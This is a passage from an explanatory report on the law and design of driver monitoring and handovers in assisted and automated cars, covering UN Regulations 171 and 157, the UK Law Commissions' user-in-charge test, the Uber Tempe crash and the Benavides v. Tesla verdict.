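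A steering-wheel weight won't fool a camera, so a car that checks both hands and eyes is harder to trick. Regulation 171 also allows the assistance to start only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor the driver for disengagement. If the car temporarily can't detect the driver's eyes during the journey, it may continue to assist but must stay in its lane. Mütze points out that people can trick cameras too. He also questions how well cameras work across different faces and lighting conditions, which matters even for drivers who aren't trying to cheat.

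A camera that wrongly flags attentive drivers can easily produce more false alarms than correct warnings, because most drivers are attentive most of the time. As an invented example, suppose a system checks a driver every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, and the driver is inattentive in 2 per cent of those checks, or about seven. If the system catches 90 per cent of the lapses but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the attentive moments, it will give six or seven correct warnings an hour and about seven false ones. A driver who found half the warnings wrong would have good reason to stop taking them seriously.

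Waiting longer before each warning reduces false alarms, because a brief misreading can end before it triggers one. But it also delays the warning to a driver who really is looking at a phone. The disagreement over 2, 3.5 or 5 seconds is partly about this trade-off, and neither the crash studies nor the regulation's text settles it without data on how often real systems misread their drivers.

Drivers who find a warning annoying may switch it off. Drivers can turn off the EU's distraction warning, but it comes back on the next time the car starts, so they have to repeat the step on every trip. With assisted driving, drivers can use the assistance only if they accept the check. A driver who doesn't want to be watched can drive manually, which keeps people most involved.

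Cameras that watch people's faces also raise privacy questions. The European Union's General Safety Regulation (2019) allows drowsiness and distraction warning systems to keep only the data they need. The systems must process that data within the car and delete it immediately afterwards, and third parties may not have access to it. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to tell buyers how the car manages their privacy.

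Deleting recordings of drivers immediately protects them from insurers, employers and the manufacturer, but it also removes evidence. After a crash, a recording of the driver's gaze could help investigators judge what the driver knew without inferring it from the crash. A manufacturer can count the warnings issued across its fleet without keeping any images. Those counts would help regulators assess the checks, but investigators could not use them to determine where a particular driver was looking.

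### Driving without hands

Under the original version of Regulation 171, drivers are expected to keep their hands on the wheel, and the car may change lanes only if the driver commands or confirms it. Later changes together relax both conditions. Each change is either a "series of amendments", which is a new version that manufacturers can use for approval, or a supplement, which modifies an existing version.

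| Version | Main change | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Hands on, with manoeuvres commanded or confirmed by the driver | In force since September 2024 |
| 01 series | Hands off and manoeuvres started by the car, on motorways | In force since September 2025 |
| Draft supplement to the 01 series | Hands off on "highway-like" roads too | Vote due in November 2026 |
| 02 series | Manoeuvres started by the car on other roads, and while the driver's hands are off the wheel | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |

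The proposal for the 01 series of amendments to Regulation 171 already covered hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024). This series appears to be the set of amendments that became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). In November 2025, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW had become the first manufacturer in Germany, and possibly anywhere, to win approval for a hands-off system under the regulation. The EU had already granted Ford and BMW exemptions to sell such systems.

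The main additions in the 02 series would let the car overtake without asking the driver, either in town with the driver's hands on the wheel or on a motorway with them off it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The series also strengthens driver monitoring and requires manufacturers to report serious crashes and submit regular data. The World Forum's administrative committee adopted it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Countries normally have six months after notification to object, so it cannot take effect before late December.

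The draft supplement would extend hands-off driving to roads that resemble motorways but are not classed as motorways. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these roads would need at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 kilometres per hour or more, a physical barrier between directions, and no junctions or crossings at road level. The car could let the driver keep their hands off the wheel at up to 130 kilometres per hour, once it had verified the type of road for at least 500 metres or 30 seconds. It would have to ask the driver to hold the wheel at least seven seconds before such a road ended, which is 253 metres at 130 kilometres per hour. It could not begin a manoeuvre if the driver had been disengaged for more than two seconds, the limit that Mütze wanted for all warnings.

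GlobalAutoRegs notes that from September 2029, countries will no longer have to accept approvals under the preceding series for cars that allow hands-off driving on highway-like roads. Until then, cars approved under different versions can be sold side by side, so drivers of similar cars may face quite different rules about keeping their hands on the wheel.

Supporters of the amendments point mainly to the benefits of common rules. UNECE has described Regulation 171 as a way to avoid duplicate testing and ensure equivalent safety among countries that recognise each other's approvals. A shared standard is also easier to scrutinise than a series of exemptions. The regulation describes assisted driving as a way to increase comfort and reduce the driver's workload. None of this is evidence that taking hands off the wheel makes driving safer, and delegates noticed that such evidence was missing.

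At the January 2026 meeting of the working party that prepares these rules, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them again. Norway raised a similar question. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. This reply explains why the amendments came so often, but it doesn't establish whether the earlier versions were safe enough to build on. The working party's chair said that any regulation was expected to improve safety, and invited delegations to send data.

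Norway also stated a formal reservation. Its representative welcomed the improved driver monitoring but warned that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. The working party adopted the draft regardless.

ETSC makes the same objection more forcefully in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). It argues that drivers become less attentive as the car drives better, yet remain legally responsible for everything the car does. It adds that a camera cannot detect whether someone facing the road is thinking about it. It also says the EU has no central agency to investigate crashes involving assisted cars, so Europe will find it hard to learn whether the new rules are working. The reporting duties in the 02 series partly address this last complaint, but manufacturers will report to the authorities that approved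 their cars, not to an independent investigator.

Victor and colleagues' experiment supports ETSC's point about cameras, but it supports the older rule on hands less. Reminders had kept the crashed drivers' hands on the wheel, but the drivers still did not understand that they had to act. The stronger reason to keep hands on the wheel is a faster takeover. In the takeover experiments described earlier, holding a device added 1.33 seconds, or 48 metres at 130 kilometres per hour, and a driver whose hands are free is more likely to pick one up. To make up for this, a hands-off system would need to detect a phone in the driver's hand as well as where the driver is looking.

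In 2020 the IIHS recommended against letting an assisted car change lanes without driver input. It argued that drivers lose track of the surrounding traffic even when they trigger the lane change themselves with a flick of a lever. A driver who has to decide on a lane change has a reason to look for a lorry in the next lane, but if the car decides, the driver has to check that decision in the few seconds before it takes effect. The original text already calls for at least three seconds' notice where possible. That may be enough time to look in the mirror, but it is short for judging a lorry's speed, given that people's speed estimates were still improving after 20 seconds of watching.

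*Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024) proposes banning these features from assisted driving until researchers agree that they are safe, and developing conditional automation instead. Mütze argues that both kinds of car steer, monitor the traffic and change lanes in much the same way, but only a conditionally automated car takes over responsibility for monitoring. Conditional automation would remove the contradiction of asking people to supervise a car that gives them almost nothing to do. However, the car would have to detect when it is reaching its limits in time to call the driver back, which is much harder to engineer than checking where the driver is looking.

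## Rules on looking away and taking back control

Conditional automation lets the person in the driver's seat stop watching the road. Buyers will want to answer email or watch a film, and a law that allows this cannot also rely on them to notice a temporary speed limit. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which events the car must detect by itself, how it must alert the person to take back control, and what it must do if the person doesn't respond.

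The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that propose law reform, spent four years on a review of automated vehicles that covered these questions. Their report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), explains where they would draw the line between driver assistance and self-driving, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 builds on their work.

### Where the duty to watch ends

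A very good assisted car may drive almost exactly like one with conditional automation, but the Law Commissions wanted the law to treat the two quite differently. They reasoned that humans "either pay attention or they do not". This is a sound basis for legal responsibility, because nobody can establish after a crash how much of the road a person had taken in, and a person whom the law allows to look away does nothing wrong by missing something. It oversimplifies the psychology, since someone watching a film may look up now and then and briefly have a usable picture of the road.

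Most respondents to the Commissions' consultation also wanted a clear line. Some worried about a car that fails often enough to be dangerous but too rarely to keep its supervisor alert, the combination that made unhandled failures more frequent in the earlier calculation. The Commissions also thought a clear line would give manufacturers a commercial reason to build cars that are safe without a human watching, because only those cars could offer their users free time.

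### The Law Commissions' test

A supervisor may have to monitor the road and traffic, the condition of the vehicle, and the way the automation drives. At the roadworks, this would mean noticing the cones, a tyre losing air, and the car's failure to change lanes. The Commissions recommended that regulators authorise a feature as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring any of these three things.

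The person with access to the controls then becomes a user-in-charge, who may look away but must be able to take over. A self-driving car may therefore issue transition demands, on three conditions:

1. The demand gives clear signals to more than one sense.
2. It gives the user-in-charge sufficient time to gain situational awareness before the transition period ends.
3. The car does enough to reduce the risk of injury or damage if the user does not take over.

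The first condition is partly meant to let people use these cars if they have hearing loss, which affects about one person in six in Britain and does not disqualify anyone from driving a car. A demand to take back control that relied only on sound would exclude some people who already drive, and someone looking elsewhere would not see a light on the dashboard, so the Commissions also wanted a vibration.

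The second condition makes situational awareness part of the legal test, although no instrument can measure it reliably in a moving car. A regulator would have to rely on takeover experiments, and a manufacturer could easily present a driver's fast first movement as evidence of regained awareness.

If the car in the roadworks example met the test, it would detect that it could not follow the cones, and would then sound a tone and shake the seat. It would keep driving while its user put down a tablet and found the lorry in the mirror. If the car failed to detect the roadworks and issued no demand, the Commissions would not expect the user to make up for its mistake, even if the cones were easy to see.

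This test falls between SAE Levels 3 and 4. It is stricter than Level 3, where the user must also respond to evident vehicle failures without a request. Unlike Level 4, it allows the manufacturer's safety case to depend partly on a person responding to a clear and timely demand.

### Why the Commissions did not set a number of seconds

Under the Commissions' scheme, the user-in-charge becomes responsible for the driving when the transition period ends, whether or not they have taken control. A manufacturer therefore has an interest in a short period, but a very short one would leave more users unable to respond in time and cause more emergency stops.

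Respondents disagreed about how long people need to take back control. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested basing the time on the activities the law permits, such as eating, texting or watching a film. Others doubted that people could ever safely take over a moving vehicle without much more than ten seconds, because they tire when they have nothing to do and lose skill when they rarely drive. Another group wanted shorter periods in urgent situations, such as when a pedestrian was at risk.

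A review published by the British government in 2021 found no single accepted takeover time, though some researchers considered ten seconds adequate. German law at the time required a "sufficient time buffer", and French law required each system to have its own specified transition period. The Commissions concluded that they lacked reliable evidence for a number, and that different roads and conditions might need different periods. They proposed that each manufacturer justify its period in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which the regulator would evaluate.

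Takeover times vary widely with the circumstances, which supports the Commissions' caution about a fixed minimum. But the evidence also supports having one, because a manufacturer can make almost any period look sufficient by testing alert volunteers in a simulator. Rules that set a minimum and also required manufacturers to justify their chosen period would guard against optimistic safety cases without assuming the minimum is long enough for every activity. The Commissions came close to this when they described the ten seconds in the existing UN rules as a floor for motorway lane-keeping.

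### Duties to act without an alert

The Commissions compared four rules or proposals, as they stood in January 2022, under which a person who is allowed to look away must sometimes act even when the car has not asked them to.

Under the SAE standard, a Level 3 user whose tyre bursts is expected to turn on the hazard lights and steer onto the hard shoulder. A blow-out is hard to miss, which is the best argument for this duty, but responding well is harder than noticing it. The Commissions pointed out that even attentive drivers often panic and brake hard, which makes matters worse, and expected someone who had been watching a film to do no better. They added that crashes involving blow-outs killed 612 people in the United States in 2019, but this figure leaves out blow-outs that ended safely, so it doesn't show how often drivers cope. Their stronger argument is that the automation, which is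 already steering, is better placed to keep the car stable.

German law allowed drivers to turn their attention away but required them to remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. They had to take over when the car prompted them to, or when they realised from "obvious circumstances" that the conditions for using the automation no longer applied. Examples in the parliamentary debate included important road signs and bad weather. The duty makes most sense for a driver who has looked up, seen thick fog and realised that the car should not be driving itself. It would be odd to let that driver go back to watching a film, and the driver may be the only remaining protection if the car has failed without giving a warning.

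The duty makes much less sense for a driver who has not looked up. The Commissions thought such a driver would probably miss both the road sign and the car's failure to obey it. Hindsight could also make a court too ready to find that the circumstances were obvious.

France required users to take over immediately to obey police and traffic officers and to make way for emergency vehicles. A siren, like a transition demand, is meant to reach people who are not looking for it, and ambulances need a clear path even before cars can recognise sirens. However, a person with a hearing impairment or loud music playing may not hear the siren, and even those who hear it at once must work out where it is coming from before they can safely move over. The duty to obey officers is harder to defend, because a person reading email has no way of noticing an officer's raised hand.

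Australia's National Transport Commission recommended in 2021 that users remain vigilant for requests from the car, mechanical failures and emergency vehicles, and that they regain control "without undue delay". This wording gives people time to rebuild their awareness, which the French duty did not. But users could face criminal penalties without knowing in advance how much delay a court would excuse. Asking them to remain vigilant also brings back a task that people have been known to perform poorly since Mackworth's experiments.

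Another of the Commissions' objections to all four duties was that a list of events that users must notice may reflect what the automation cannot do rather than what a distracted person can do. A manufacturer could then blame the user for a gap in its own system. The great majority of respondents agreed that users should have to react only to a transition demand. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders agreed in principle but asked about a small fire inside the car. The Commissions accepted that anyone in the car should respond sensibly to a fire, because putting it out or getting out is not driving.

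They did not require a car to handle every conceivable event, and gave a meteor strike and an aircraft landing on the motorway as examples of events that regulators could ignore. Floods and emergency vehicles are far more common, and a car that cannot handle them must recognise them and issue a demand in time.

A drawback of the Commissions' rule is that a user who happens to see danger that the car has missed would have no duty to brake. A duty to respond only to dangers the user had noticed would avoid this, but it would be hard to prove what the user had noticed, and the duty could encourage people to grab the wheel before they understood the traffic. Most of the safety benefit has to come from the car in any case, because a legal duty cannot make someone see a hazard while they are looking at a screen.

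### Ten seconds, then a stop

UN Regulation 157 is the main international rule in force for conditional automation. Since January 2021 it has set requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed on motorways and similar roads.

When a transition demand begins, the car must give clear visual and audible warnings. According to the Commissions, its entertainment and information screen must also immediately stop showing other content. This removes a distraction and helps a driver absorbed in a film notice that something has changed. The car must then give the driver at least ten seconds to respond and take control. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that if the driver does not respond, the car must begin what the regulation calls a minimal risk manoeuvre and stop.

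In the table, the car travels at a constant 130 kilometres per hour until the manoeuvre begins. The assumed braking rate of 4 m/s² is firm but well below that of an emergency stop.

| Time since the demand began | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Warnings start and the screen cuts out | 0 m |
| 10 s | Minimum response time ends and the car starts to brake | 361 m |
| 19 s | The car is stationary | 524 m |

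A car that needs half a kilometre to hand over or stop must detect conditions beyond its limits at least that far ahead, unless it slows down sooner or can safely keep driving while it waits for a person to take over. If a hazard appears closer than that, the car must be able to brake or steer round it on its own.

The stop will also happen fairly regularly once many people use these cars, because ten seconds is still too short for a small share of drivers. Where the car stops therefore matters a great deal. A substantial minority of respondents to the Commissions thought a car should not count as self-driving unless it could leave the active lanes before stopping. The Commissions disagreed because some British motorways have no hard shoulder, so the rule would demand more of the automation than of a human driver. They also feared that it would delay cars that might save lives overall. They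 expected the car at least to make a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing, and left regulators free to require more.

This minimum is low for a fast road, where a stationary car endangers the traffic behind it. The Commissions suggested that road authorities could help by closing the lane immediately. They also wanted manufacturers to disclose how often users would probably miss a demand, which would let a regulator weigh the risk of the stop by how often it would happen. A car whose users almost always respond could reasonably have a simpler stopping manoeuvre than one whose users often do not.

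Stopping in lane also makes SAE Levels 3 and 4 harder to tell apart. Under the standard, a Level 4 system can reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, which may mean anything from driving to a depot to stopping in the vehicle's current path. Some Level 3 systems can also stop in their current path. The Commissions therefore based their test on monitoring and did not try to separate the two levels.

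### Screens, phones and sleep

Permitted activities and transition periods depend on each other because people take longer to leave a more absorbing activity. If each manufacturer published its own list, people who changed cars could easily get the rules wrong. The Commissions therefore wanted regulators to work with manufacturers on a standard list for each type of feature and to include guidance in the Highway Code, Britain's official road guide. Guidance alone has limited reach, since a third of motorists said in a 2019 poll that they had not read the Code since passing their driving test.

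The Commissions proposed criminal offences for the activities that worried respondents most. A user-in-charge would commit an offence by using a handheld phone or similar device, by sitting in view of a screen that does not cut out when a transition demand begins, or by sleeping. Ministers could later relax these rules without a new Act if evidence showed that doing so was safe.

There are reasons to treat phones and built-in screens differently, even when both show the same email. In the takeover experiments, holding a device delayed people far more than a visual task that left their hands free. A phone also keeps showing the email after the alarm sounds, and the user has to put it somewhere. Some respondents also worried that a screen balanced on someone's lap could injure them if the airbag went off.

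By the same reasoning, a thick paperback is at least as bad as a phone, since it occupies the hands and cannot switch off automatically. The proposed offences do not mention books, so reading one would fall under the guidance. Leaving such activities to guidance is a sensible compromise because they are less common and less tempting than phone use, but the line between legal and illegal activities then does not follow takeover time exactly.

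Sleep is harder to regulate because people do not always choose it. A person with nothing to do on a long motorway drive may fall asleep without noticing how tired they are. The Commissions expected users to watch for their own drowsiness, even in a car that also checks for it. A criminal penalty can discourage someone from reclining the seat for a nap, but it can do little to stop them from dozing off during a film, so the car has to detect sleep and respond to it.

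The UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, which deals with the conduct of drivers, addressed the same problem in a draft resolution of July 2021. It had not adopted the draft when the Commissions reported. The draft asked drivers to stay physically and mentally able to take over and to avoid any activity that might impede this. It asked manufacturers to explain the driver's role, avoid misleading product names and build systems that check whether the driver is ready to respond. The draft did not list permitted activities and left countries to choose appropriate measures. Its standard is sensible but hard for a driver to apply, because few people know how long they would need to shift their attention from another task back to driving.

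### Taking over by accident

A person can also take back control too easily. Someone reaching for a dropped bottle may knock the steering wheel, or a driver startled by the alarm may grab it before looking up. If either movement counts as a takeover, control passes to someone who does not know what is on the road and may not know they are now driving.

The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, an insurers' research centre, recommended an "offer and confirm" procedure, in which the car offers control and the driver has to confirm it. Under the draft UN resolution, the automation should similarly keep driving until the driver has intentionally taken control, and then check that the driver is in control. Under Regulation 157, the driver's steering input already has to exceed a reasonable threshold before it overrides the system. The Commissions suggested that regulators might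 also require the car to check the direction of the driver's gaze and head.

These checks would help with the problem described earlier, that drivers tend to put their hands back on the wheel before they understand the situation. But the checks also add a step in an emergency. A driver who looks up, sees a child in the road and swerves should not have to press a button first, so it is safer to confirm the takeover by a firm steering movement with eyes on the road than by a separate control.

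### Transition demands in British law

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopts the main idea of the Law Commissions' test. According to the Department for Transport, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment, not a person, controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government must be satisfied that a vehicle can do this safely and legally before authorising it.

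The Act also sets further conditions for a transition demand. So far as reasonably practicable, anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge must be able to perceive the demand, with particular regard to people with disabilities. The transition period must be long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then do so, and the vehicle must keep driving itself safely and legally until the period ends. The vehicle must then give a further signal that the period has ended, and deal safely with the situation if the user has not taken over.

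The signal at the end supports mode awareness, because a user who has put down a tablet and is checking the mirrors might otherwise believe that the car is still driving. The signal also marks the moment when the user loses most of the immunity from prosecution that applies while the car drives itself.

The department describes a user-in-charge much as the Commissions proposed. The user must be awake, in the driving seat, licensed, and within the limits for alcohol and drugs. They do not have to watch the road and may use a built-in screen that switches off when a demand begins, but the ban on mobile phones still applies.

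The Act doesn't set a length for the transition period. The department left this to later regulations and technical standards, and invited evidence between December 2025 and March 2026. It asked whether there should be a stated minimum like the ten seconds in Regulation 157, which it called a "de facto international benchmark", and whether transition demands should differ between situations or users. It also asked whether users-in-charge need special training, how often they should repeat it, and whether different makes of car should follow a common standard for the alert.

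The case for a common alert is fairly strong. People take over faster with practice, and a familiar alert would let them use more of that practice in a hired or borrowed car. But a standard fixed too early could lock in a poor design. A standard could secure much of the benefit by specifying the basic meaning and minimum strength of the signals and leaving manufacturers to improve the rest.

Varying the period by user, as the adaptive time budgets described earlier do, is harder. Legal responsibility would then pass at a time that depends on the car's estimate of the user, and the user would need to know that time.

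In June 2026 the British government published *Automated vehicles*, a consultation on the safety principles that ministers will use when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. The draft sets the standard at that of careful and competent human drivers. Under the eighth principle, the vehicle itself should detect and respond safely to instructions from emergency services, a responsibility that French law placed partly on the user. Under the ninth, the vehicle should recognise its limits and have a strategy for when it may exceed them.

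The draft principles do not cover the safety of the handover. According to the consultation, they concern the vehicle's ability to drive itself, and other parts of the regulatory framework will deal with returning control to the user-in-charge. The two are legally separate, but their risks overlap. Suppose a car drives to the standard of a careful and competent driver until it hands over, and its user hits a lorry four seconds later while still working out the traffic. The crash would probably not have happened without the handover. Ministers must assess the performance of self-driving vehicles every year, and they will miss crashes like this if they count only those that occur while the automation is on.

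### The new UN regulation on automated driving systems

Regulation 157 covers one kind of motorway feature. A broader UN regulation will cover automated driving systems in general, including those that need no one in the driving seat. The Straits Times reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) that a UN agency announced the regulation's adoption on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it cannot apply before the end of January 2027.

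The new regulation relies less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which describes the draft, says manufacturers must use a safety case to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They must also show how it manages transitions between automated and manual control. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a leader of the drafting group told a World Forum session in March that the rules depended more on manufacturers' safety management and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail criteria.

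The draft that the Department for Transport described in late 2025 also set no minimum transition period, and left each manufacturer to justify its choice in the safety case. The world's rules may therefore move from ten seconds towards the Law Commissions' "sufficient time". That suits a regulation covering both slow shuttles and fast motorway cars, but it depends heavily on whether approval authorities have the expertise to challenge a manufacturer's evidence. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tests should include a range of people like those who will use the system, and not only engineers. This would address one weakness of manufacturers' trials, in which trained test drivers take over unusually fast.

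*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security software company AUTOCRYPT, says that the system must verify that the user is ready before handing over control and, if nobody responds, must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition". For part of the readiness check, the drafters' working papers refer to the user's gaze towards "the driving task relevant area". Guidance that the drafting group accepted in spring 2026 divides this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, a look at one zone may be enough.

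This is looser than the rule for assisted driving in Regulation 171, under which looking at the instrument panel never counts. The rules differ because a person about to take over has to read the car's messages. But someone who has looked only at the instruments would not yet have seen a lorry ahead. A strict authority could also require a look at the road, and a mirror check before a handover that leads straight into a lane change.

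The regulation also offers a way to resolve the disagreement over emergency vehicles. Under guidance that Britain proposed in April, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the system must have a strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from police and similar officials, whether given by lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs. It may respond by handing control to the user, if the car has one who can take over. The car detects the instructions, and the user has to act only after a demand from the car, as the Law Commissions wanted.

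Handing control to the user takes time, but officials often want an immediate response. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 139 metres in ten seconds and could pass the officer who ordered it to stop. A later proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, adds that the system must manage its response appropriately during the handover. In practice, this should mean slowing down or making room for an ambulance while the user prepares to take over.

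Drafters have put off dealing with one kind of handover, in which a car passes control to the driver but leaves some of its assistance on. A driver who was free to watch a film must then supervise the steering. In May 2026 the drafting group listed transitions from automated driving to driver assistance among the provisions that need amendment or improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Mode awareness is especially demanding in these transitions because the wheel may keep turning by itself even though the driver is now responsible for watching the road.

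## Who is held responsible when a supervisor fails to notice

A driver who misses a hazard while supervising a car may face criminal charges and a claim for damages, and so may the company that built the car. In principle, these threats could encourage drivers to watch the road and manufacturers to build cars that detect when drivers stop watching. But punishment can deter only inattention that people choose, while better design can also help drivers who are trying to watch.

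### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automation failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign legal fault. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a cabin camera.

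| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Approaches at about 45 mph (72 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg, but never identifies her as a pedestrian or predicts her path | Still looking down |
| 3.9 s | Leaves a curve, 74 metres from the point of impact | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Has not braked hard | Looks up |
| 0.02 s | Travels at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Begins to steer |

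A television show had been streaming on Vasquez's account for the whole trip, and she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Attention would not have guaranteed this, since more than a quarter of the drivers in Victor's test-track experiment hit an obstacle they were looking at, but Vasquez left herself about one second to notice and respond.

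The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a failure to counter automation complacency. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Uber's replacement would brake in an emergency only if it could prevent the collision, and otherwise left emergency braking to the operator. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its standard braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

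About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car, who might have seen Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone away. The remaining operator had to both watch the road and log events on the tablet. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the failures of both the car and the operator as symptoms of an ineffective safety culture, according to TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*. The NTSB also cited two other factors, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

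The board called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is only partly convincing. Complacency may explain why she felt safe looking away, but she chose to stream a show, and most people who grow complacent about a machine do not do that.

### How the prosecution ended

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another Arizona county. That county's attorney wrote back that she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but did not explain why (Polk, 2019). She returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when.

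Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completes the probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by sending her out alone. The prosecutor replied that she had had "one job and one job only". Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury decided how much Uber was to blame.

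### Whether fear of punishment keeps people watching

Uber's operators already had reasons to fear punishment. Arizona law bans drivers from watching video, and Uber's written policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking this policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest.

These cases show that the threat did not stop every operator from using a phone, but not how many it deterred. The number of offenders may have been much higher, because managers seldom looked at the cabin recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. If managers had checked one shift in 200, an operator who watched television on every shift could have expected to go undetected for most of a working year.

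Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the penalty. Uber acted on the same idea when it resumed testing, installing cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and report it to a supervisor. Operators now have good reason to expect that someone will notice, and the chime also helps those whose minds wander unintentionally.

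Vasquez's trip shows how much the timing of such a warning matters. Her final look down lasted about five seconds. A warning after five seconds, the limit in UN Regulation 171, would have sounded as she was already looking up. A warning after 3.5 seconds would have come about 2.5 seconds before the crash. But under the same regulation, a car would have begun a controlled stop 18 seconds into her earlier 26.5-second look, regardless of whether she feared losing her job.

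### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with its Autopilot assistance switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent at fault and the driver 67 per cent. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, and $200 million in punitive damages for its own conduct, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

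Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which has not yet ruled. The company argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). At trial, it stressed that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

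The attorneys general of the three states have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, a cap they say Florida law requires. If the cap is calculated from the $43 million, Tesla's total would fall from $243 million to about $172 million. A bill in Florida's senate to restrict the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in March 2026, but its sponsor could reintroduce it.

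### Whether liability changes the design

Supporters of both sides in the Benavides appeal make claims about incentives. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers says product liability and punitive damages encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). A manufacturers' association says the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). All these groups have an interest in the outcome, and each prediction could be partly right.

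Uber's changes after the Tempe crash are the most detailed evidence of how a company redesigned a supervisor's job. Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber put a second operator back in the car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a mandatory break after two. It also reprogrammed the car to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

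It is hard to say how much liability contributed to these changes. Uber made its changes before it learned that it would not face charges, so fear of prosecution may have played a part. But Arizona had suspended the company's testing permission eight days after the crash, and Uber also had to repair its reputation. Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall followed a regulator's investigation, so the effect of liability is hard to isolate there too. Comparing how manufacturers monitor drivers under different liability rules would give better evidence, but most sell much the same car everywhere.

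### Three ways to assign responsibility

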